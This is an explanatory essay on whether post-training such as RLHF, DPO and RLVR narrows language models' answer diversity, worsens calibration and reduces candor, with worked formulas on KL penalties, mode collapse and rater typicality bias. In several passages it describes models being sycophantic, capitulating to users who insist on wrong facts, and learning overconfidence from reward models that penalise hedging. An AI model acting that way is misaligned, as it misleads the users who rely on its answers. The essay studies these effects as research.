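# Whether safety training makes language models less varied, less calibrated and less candid

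## What safety training is and which traits it may weaken

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers build one in two broad phases. They first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In the second phase, called post-training, they train the model further so that it follows instructions, answers politely and declines to help with dangerous things. People often call all of post-training "safety training" or "alignment", although only a small part of it concerns safety.

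Researchers have worried since about 2021 that post-training also weakens models in some ways. They now suspect it reduces three traits: the variety of a model's answers, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, and its readiness to tell users they are wrong.

### What each stage rewards

In the first phase, training raises the probability that the model gives to the text that actually came next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the quantity to minimise as the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, including those of rare continuations. For example, if one word follows a certain opening 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, a model that splits its probability 70 to 30 scores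 better than one that gives all of it to the more common word.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the statistics of text rather than for giving users what they want, which Chaudhari and colleagues call an "objective mismatch". The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training calculation hardly changes, but the model now learns from a small set of approved answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. They ran through the examples 16 times because people liked the resulting answers better, even though the model's fit to held-out examples got worse after the first pass.

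Preference training comes next and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of this training, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They trained a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first to the second. The language model then produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Proportions no longer affect the reward itself, so a good answer gets the same score whether the model gives it once in ten tries or every time.

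One term in the formula holds the model back. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training maximises is

reward(x, y) − β · log [ p_new(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ].

The second part is the KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the difference between two probability distributions it uses). It penalizes the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model, and beta sets the penalty's weight. If the reference model gave an answer a probability of 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.8, the natural log of the ratio is about 2.1, so with a beta of 0.1 that answer loses 0.21 from its reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Their reference was the model after SFT, not the base model, so the penalty could not restore variety that SFT had already removed.

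Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The judgements need not come from people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. For the reasoning version, the researchers took each preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. That stage therefore rewards whatever distinguishes a strong model's answers from a weak model's.

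The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running the model's code against tests. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Ettinger and colleagues also included ordinary chat prompts, whose answers no program can check, and had another language model grade those answers between 0 and 1. They dropped the KL penalty from this stage, which had restricted how far each update could move the model, and found that training stayed stable without it.

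### Where the safety content enters

Safety content is the part of post-training aimed at harm. It includes examples of refusals, judgements of which answer is less harmful, and data meant to reduce bias. In preference training, it can be a separate dataset. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic collected one set of judgements for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, because the two often conflict. For the harmlessness set, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and then labelled the replies. Anthropic trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both sets. For InstructGPT, by contrast, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they gathered training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

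Olmo 3 describes a more recent recipe. About 90,000 (4%) of the roughly 2.27 million SFT examples that Ettinger and colleagues list for the smaller reasoning model concern safety, as do 6% of the 200,000 DPO pairs. Their list of prompts for the reinforcement learning stage has no safety category.

Most of the change in behavior happens early. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. In the ordinary chat version, the rate was 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% in the finished model; DPO raised it slightly, and reinforcement learning partly reversed the increase. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports the same pattern in other model families, where base models almost never refuse and instruction-tuned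 ones refuse reliably. Developers can also start before SFT. In the experiments of *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), adding safety text to the last part of pretraining lowered capability slightly at that stage and almost no further during DPO.

Training that isn't about safety can also change how safely a model behaves. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 in which reinforcement learning on a single kind of task was applied directly to the base model. Training on precise instruction following lowered the unsafe rate to 10.3%, while training on general chat raised it to 55.7%.

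Most studies of lost traits compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they measure the combined effect of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. If an Olmo-like model became less varied after all this training, the cause might be the 90,000 safety examples, the other 2.2 million examples of mathematics, code and chat, or the later stages. Testing the model after every stage narrows down the cause but doesn't separate the safety data from everything else in that stage. Isolating the effect of safety data requires pairs of models that differ in little else, and such pairs are scarce.

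### Diversity, calibration and candor

Diversity is how much a model's answers differ in meaning across many samples from the same prompt. If someone asks for a joke about coffee in ten separate conversations and nine of the jokes use the pun that the coffee got mugged, diversity is low, even if each joke is worded differently. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which nearly all samples are versions of one answer.

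Researchers can measure diversity as the average distance in meaning between pairs of samples. Another model turns each joke into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Suppose two versions of the same joke are at distance 0 and two unrelated jokes are at distance 1. Ten jokes make 45 pairs. If nine are versions of the mugging joke and one is unrelated, 36 pairs are at distance 0 and 9 are at distance 1, so the average is 0.2. Ten unrelated jokes would average 1.

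Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of variety one might want from a model. It can set out the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer, take up a particular perspective when told to (steerability), or give answers that, over many samples, match the spread of opinion in some population. An assistant that gives the same balanced survey of a moral dispute every time has very low diversity across samples, but it may still do the first well.

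Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes calibration in its description of an honest assistant, which should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

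The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 10 points. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero.

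Candor means telling a user what the model's evidence supports, even when that means saying the user is wrong. Suppose a user writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, the model replies that it fell in 1989, and the user insists on 1991. A candid model stays with 1989 and explains why. Dropping the date merely because the user objected is capitulation, though a model may be right to change its answer when a user offers a good argument. Sycophancy is the broader habit of agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence does not support it.

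Candor is the hardest of the three to measure directly. Ouyang and colleagues noted that testing honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief". Nobody could determine that belief from the network, so they tested whether the model's statements were true instead.

### How the worry arose

Researchers first worried that making a model safer and more helpful might make it worse at other tasks, an effect they called an "alignment tax" in 2021 and 2022. Askell and colleagues tested a mild intervention, which was to give models a long prompt instead of retraining them. The prompt contained fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing computer code, small models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a word-prediction test, the prompt made models slightly worse,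 and model size had little influence on this effect. The researchers cautioned that stronger interventions might still make models worse at other tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that, after RLHF, their InstructGPT models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original prediction training back into the reinforcement learning stage removed much of the loss, and contractors liked the answers just as well. The models also became more truthful. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

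Safety training can still reduce a model's other abilities, but the size of the loss depends on the training recipe. In a trial, Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to two small supervised fine-tuning mixes. With one mix, the average test score rose from 39.2 to 40.9, almost entirely because of one chat-quality test, while both coding scores fell. With the other, the average fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and one coding test accounted for more than half of the drop.

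None of these tests would detect a model that began to give everyone the same answer. That complaint became prominent in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, changed little at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9. Even when the middle of a reply was rewritten by hand, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

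The post originally named RLHF in its title as the cause. The current version opens with a correction that text-davinci-002 had probably never gone through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on demonstrations and highly rated samples, which is closer to SFT. In early 2023, another post from the same company, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, compared it with text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF and did not show the fixation on 97. The post suggested that this was because of RLHF's KL penalty, which plain fine-tuning usually lacks.

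This evidence is thin because it comes from a few prompts and from models whose training OpenAI had barely described. It shows that SFT alone can make a model's output less varied, but not that RLHF is harmless. A commenter found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous at poetry and objected that the comparison measured only the spread of next-word probabilities. A model can look varied by that measure even if all its stories end in a wedding party. The commenter proposed measuring distances between embeddings, but the post's author replied that they had already tried this and got large distances for answers that were plainly alike. A note added later to the post covers OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which showed poorer calibration after RLHF.

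Researchers also suspected that safety training makes models less candid. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people may rate a confident wrong answer highly and so teach a model to sound sure. They also thought RLHF could amplify sycophancy. But base models are sycophantic too, and they wrote that how much of it RLHF causes "remains unclear".

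Researchers have since explained the losses in four main ways. Some argue that maximising a reward inherently narrows a model, because always giving the top-scoring answer scores higher on average than giving a mixture of good ones. Others point to the human judges, who prefer familiar, confident and agreeable answers, which the model then learns to produce. A third group argues that post-training removes little of use, since most of the missing answers were poor and a suitable prompt can bring back many of the rest. A fourth blames particular choices of data and reward, which developers could change while still producing a safe and helpful assistant.

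## The view that rewarding the best answer narrows a model by design

Suppose a reward model scores one joke about coffee at 1.0 and another at 0.9. A language model that tells each joke half the time averages 0.95, while one that always tells the first joke averages 1.0. If training maximises only average reward, the model will eventually stop telling the second joke, even though people like it almost as much.

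Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) put this argument in general form in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A model always earns the highest average reward by giving only the top-scoring answer, or only the top-scoring answers if several tie. They called the result distribution collapse. It would happen even if the model tried every possible text during training and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

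Narrowing may be fine for some tasks, since someone who asks for a translation usually wants only the best one. Korbak and colleagues accepted this but pointed out two problems. A model that gives only one answer no longer shows how uncertain it is. The most likely output is also often poor, and methods that consider the full range of possible outputs can do much better.

### What the KL penalty changes

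Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which might preserve some variety. For a model that training has optimised perfectly, it is possible to work out exactly how much. Write p(y) for the probability that the new model gives to an answer y, p_ref(y) for the reference model's probability and R(y) for the reward. Training maximises

J = Σ p(y) · [ R(y) − β · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) ],

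where the sum runs over all possible answers to the prompt. Now define a target distribution

q(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives R(y) = β · log( q(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. When this replaces R(y) in the first formula, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J = β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

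The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of the new model from q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore q, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Z is the same for every answer, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

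q(y1) / q(y2) = [ p_ref(y1) / p_ref(y2) ] · exp( [ R(y1) − R(y2) ] / β ).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on this ratio. They argue that successful training should produce collapse. Under common settings, the target q has most of its probability on one kind of answer, so better data, more computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target.

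### Near-ties, exact ties and split votes

If the reference model tells the two coffee jokes equally often, the ratio of the first joke's probability to the second's depends only on the reward gap of 0.1 and on beta. With a beta of 0.1, the ratio is exp(1), or about 2.7, so the model tells the first joke 73% of the time and the second 27%. With a beta of 0.01, the ratio is exp(10), and the second joke appears about once in 22,000 tries. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a beta of 0.001 as common, which makes the ratio greater than 10^43.

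The penalty has so little effect because it grows only slightly when a model gives up variety. Switching from an even split between two jokes to always telling one of them adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. At a beta of 0.01, that increases the penalty by 0.0069, while always telling the better joke raises the reward by 0.05. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

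When two answers earn exactly the same reward, however, the exponential term equals 1, and the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. This applies to right answers in RLVR, which typically all earn 1. Suppose a reference model solves a geometry problem with algebra in 45% of its tries, with a diagram in 5%, and fails in the other half. At the optimum with a small beta, the trained model almost never fails, and it uses algebra about 90% of the time and a diagram about 10%. The ratio of algebra to diagrams is 9 to 1 both before and after training, at any beta.

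GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a defect because training never helps a rare solution catch up with a common one. But the right answers are still as varied as before. The diagram method has become twice as frequent, and only wrong answers have disappeared. For this kind of reward, "designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of the optimum, unless the reference model already gave nearly all its right answers in one form.

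The view has its most striking result where people disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, considered two answers to a prompt, of which a share s of raters prefers the first. A well-fitted reward model makes the gap between the two scores equal to the log odds, log[s/(1 − s)]. Putting that gap into the formula above shows that each answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to

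p_ref(y) · (share of raters who prefer y)^(1/β).

If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the reference model gives both answers equal probability and beta is 0.1, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities after training is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, so the majority's answer gets about 98%. This is equivalent to treating the same vote as ten independent pieces of evidence. The result holds for both RLHF and DPO because they have the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1.

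The table shows how often the more popular answer appears at the optimum when the reference model favors neither. The second row represents the two coffee jokes, because a reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.1 from a 52.5% majority.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
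| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A beta of 1 reproduces the vote, but that is ten to a hundred times the usual setting.

Slocum and colleagues also proved a version for more than two answers, assuming that a single set of scores can describe the raters' choices. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that favors none of the four answers, the optimal model's answer is a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

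The same amplification would apply to trivial preferences. If raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a small beta can still make the model stop using the other. Amplification could also harm calibration, because a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer looks certain whether or not it is right.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that the mismatch with human opinion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Earlier explanations had often attributed the mismatch to reward models that were too simple or fit limited data too closely. The trained model also inherits the reference model's leanings. If the reference model favors one answer by 9 to 1 and raters split evenly, the trained model still favors that answer by 9 to 1. All of this can happen with unbiased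 raters, and the same process would magnify any bias they had.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct date for the fall of the Berlin Wall and the rest misread the question, a model should give the correct date every time. It should not tell one kind of story every time just because 60% of raters prefer it, but the formula does not distinguish differences in taste from errors.

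### Whether a different penalty would help

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers and is large when that model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and is large when the new model stops giving some of them. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as concentrating on one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all of them, so switching to forward KL looks like an obvious remedy for narrowing.

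GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to reproduce both peaks will do so under either measure. What matters then is the target, and a forward penalty produces a different one:

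q_fwd(y) = β · p_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. As beta shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, the denominator for the best answer approaches zero, and that answer takes nearly all the probability. Two answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so a 9 to 1 ratio again stays 9 to 1.

The forward penalty concentrates a model's answers much less, however. With a beta of 0.01, it splits the two coffee jokes about 95 to 5, whereas the reverse penalty leaves the second joke 0.005%. This may help explain why experiments with penalties like the forward one look better than the theory suggests. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and write database queries, using penalties that encourage a model to keep covering the range of answers the original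 model gave. Their models improved both at solving a problem on the first try and at solving it at least once in several tries, which normally requires some variety.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* goes further and blames reverse KL directly, arguing that training reinforces the first high-scoring solution it finds and stops exploring others. The two accounts may describe different stages of training. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the end point of perfect training. In real training with a reverse KL penalty, the model learns from its own samples, so it gets no further signal about a solution it has stopped producing, even if the target includes that solution.

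Xiao and colleagues similarly found that no penalty in a broader family, known as f-divergences, makes a model match the spread of human preferences. Both groups, like Slocum and colleagues, propose changing the reward or the penalty so that the target itself is varied.

### How training can narrow a model before it reaches the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a second argument, which concerns the path of training rather than its end. They simplify the problem to a model that chooses among a few outcomes and has one adjustable number for each. Training changes these numbers in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they prove that

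rate of change of log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the model's current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because the model learns from its own samples, so a common outcome gets more updates than a rare one. If two right answers earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, and the more common one pulls ahead. It then gets an even larger share of the updates.

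Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% and wrong answers 60%, and that right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6, and their terms in the equation are 0.18 and 0.06. If the wrong answers are treated as a single outcome, the equation makes A about 8 times as likely as B once errors have fallen to 10%, and about 24 times as likely once they have fallen to 1%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the original ratio of 3 to 1.

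Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but in their equation the drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantages shrink toward zero. If every outcome the model still produces earns the same reward, the ratio stops changing. They also write that the equation holds with a KL penalty as long as training still maximises expected reward, but adding a penalty changes what training maximises. Elsewhere they say more modestly that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. Their argument therefore applies best to training without a penalty, such as the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. Any mixture of top-scoring answers would earn the maximum reward there, so the narrowing comes from how the model learns rather than from the objective.

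Small experiments support the idea of a feedback loop. Sinha and colleagues set up a grid with two end points that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a model on it with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares answers within a group, and added a bonus for randomness. The model found both end points early, but by the end of training nearly all its samples went to the one with 35 paths.

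GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded it equally for either. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model was already more likely to pick at the start, and the rest on 2. The formula for the optimum can't explain the runs that ended on 2, because equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. A feedback loop that amplifies chance differences could explain them.

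A larger test used puzzles with many valid solutions, such as listing every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. A model with 4 billion parameters found 16% of the valid diagrams after GRPO with a KL penalty. When Sinha and colleagues changed only how the rewards counted rare answers, it found 44%. This is good evidence that the reward calculation affects variety, but it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed, because the results weren't compared with the model before training.

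### How well the argument fits real models

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give. The model therefore cannot become deterministic, and the paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues also argued that the penalty maintains the original model's variety. They read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

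The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be far too small to matter. A coffee joke with a probability of 0.005% would appear about once in 20,000 requests. The Bayesian reading has a similar weakness, since strong enough evidence overwhelms any prior, and a small beta makes weak evidence count as strong.

A more serious objection is that real training stops well before the optimum, and a theory that describes the optimum explains little about how quickly a model approaches it. Korbak and colleagues noted that their theory could not explain why, in Anthropic's RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model as training went on.

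Developers can also limit the distance directly. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing beta. It raised beta when the model moved too far from the original and lowered it when the model stayed too close. How much this protects variety depends on the target. Dropping nine of ten equally likely answers adds only about 2.3 to the divergence, so a high target would still allow the model to collapse on many prompts.

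Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early cannot remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the model toward a skewed target. They are right about the direction of the effect, but their argument does not establish its size. GX-Chen and colleagues found a small effect in their one realistic chat experiment, which used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real users' prompts. Before training, ten samples for the same prompt contained 4.01 distinct answers on average. After training with two standard algorithms, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88, and both differences were within the margin of error. The average distance in meaning between samples fell by about 12%, while the variety of wording rose.

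The starting model had already been post-trained, so it may have had less variety left to lose. When GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards to give the target more variety, the number of distinct answers rose to between 4.1 and 4.6, but the distance in meaning between answers did not recover. The experiment gives the theory only mixed support.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, while models that went through every stage kept only 34% to 38%. This suggests that maximising reward is not enough to collapse a model's diversity, even without a KL penalty.

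Defenders of the view could reply in two ways. First, most of the training used right-or-wrong rewards, for which the optimum under a penalty preserves the ratios between the probabilities of right answers, and the feedback loop may not have had time to have much effect. Second, the reward was unrelated to some of the tests. In creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the versions trained only with reinforcement learning wrote stories about as good as the base model's, which suggests that training had barely changed that ability. Both replies are plausible, but defenders who make them give up the claim that rewarding the best answer must noticeably narrow a model in practice.

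The view also has trouble explaining the effects of SFT, which involves no reward but probably made text-davinci-002 repetitive. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a partial answer in their discussion of methods that train a model on its own high-scoring outputs. Selecting outputs this way works like a reward, because the model learns to imitate a target concentrated on high-scoring answers. This could explain the effect of the highly rated samples that OpenAI used, but not narrowing caused by ordinary demonstrations.

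The size of the effect depends on how close a model is to the optimum, and nobody has shown how close widely used assistants come. Under the formula, the log of p(y)/p_ref(y) for a model at the optimum should rise by 1/β for every extra point of reward. A developer who has the reward model and both sets of probabilities could measure how much of that slope training has produced, and check whether the model has become most repetitive on the prompts with the steepest slopes.

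## The view that human judges prefer the familiar, the confident and the agreeable

When two coffee jokes get the same reward, a KL penalty keeps them in the proportions they had in the reference model. Some researchers doubt that equally good jokes get equal rewards in practice. People comparing them may prefer the one that sounds familiar, and a reward model trained on their judgements will reward familiarity as if it were quality. Better optimisation can't remove this bias, because it is part of the reward.

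If human judges favor familiar answers, training on their preferences should make models less varied. Favoring confident answers should make models less calibrated, and favoring agreement should make them less candid. To make the case for any of these effects, researchers need to show that judges have the bias, that reward models learn it and that training passes it on to language models. Most studies cover only some of these steps.

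### Familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the most precise version of this argument in *Verbalized Sampling*. They start from findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. They therefore expect people who judge a model's answers to prefer familiar, easily processed text, and they call this preference typicality bias.

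To measure how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model gives high probability to conventional text. Their formula for the reward is

R(y) = R_true(y) + α · log p_ref(y) + ε,

where R_true is the answer's real quality, alpha is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. With a KL penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). The bias adds a factor of exp(α · log p_ref(y) / β), which equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The optimum is therefore proportional to

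p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( R_true(y) / β ).

For two answers of equal quality, the second factor also cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

q(y1) / q(y2) = [ p_ref(y1) / p_ref(y2) ]^(1 + α/β).

If alpha is zero, the exponent is 1 and training does not change the ratio. Any positive alpha widens it. Suppose the reference model produces the mugging joke three times as often as another joke that is just as good. If alpha equals beta, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1. If alpha is five times beta, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 729 to 1. When responses are equally good, the judges favor the one the model already produces most often, so the effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature.

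Zhang and colleagues tested for a bias toward familiar text in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Alpha, the estimated strength of the bias, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, alpha fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

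Alpha and beta can't be put straight into the exponent because they have different units. The fit used the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the KL penalty applies to the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers that are both n tokens long, the exponent is therefore 1 + α/(nβ). With an alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, leaving out n would give an exponent of 6.7 and turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into about 1,570 to 1. If each joke has 20 tokens, the correct exponent is about 1.29, and the ratio rises only to about 4.1 to 1. With a beta of 0.01, the exponent is 3.85 and the ratio is about 69 to 1. The same raters could thus cause severe narrowing or hardly any, depending on beta and the length of the answers.

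The fit also uses the correctness rating as a proxy for an answer's true quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a garbled answer is unhelpful as well as improbable under the base model. Some of the measured alpha may therefore reflect sensible preferences for well-written text. Length could also contribute, if raters like longer answers and a base model assigns a higher average probability to the tokens in longer texts.

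Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points. This comparison is weaker because it doesn't control for correctness, so it can't distinguish a preference for typical text from a preference for good text. One of the datasets also contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

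These results are good evidence that people's ratings go up with typicality, but they don't show how much of a trained assistant's repetitiveness comes from this. Zhang and colleagues call the bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, which would require a comparison between models trained with the bias and models trained without it. (They propose a way around it at the prompting stage, by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities.)

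The theory predicts that alpha should be zero in RLVR, because a program that checks a mathematical result gives no extra credit for familiar wording. Right answers should therefore keep their original proportions. This fits the small loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found in versions of Olmo 3 trained only with reinforcement learning. However, like the view that reward maximisation is to blame, the theory explains little about SFT on ordinary demonstrations, where nobody compares two answers.

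### Confident answers

Judges seem to dislike hedging more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the preference datasets behind an open reward model for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

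The same leaning was stronger in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Penalizing hedging is enough to make a model seem confident, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

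The differences in the preference data are only about half a percentage point, and they may not reflect a bias. Writers often hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged answers may be worse on average. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to change the expressed confidence while keeping the answer the same.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers. They used RewardBench, a standard set of better and worse answers for testing reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with 0 to 3, even when it was one of the worse answers. The effect was smaller when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score, so the unusual format probably accounts for part of it.

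Newer reward models also penalise hedging in ordinary language. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. A good reward model should score a hedged right answer slightly below a plain right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. All five scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged one significantly more often than the reverse. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

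Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each reward model's internal activity that tracked hedging. Each model now scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models therefore contained some information about how likely they were to be right, which a general penalty on hedging had obscured.

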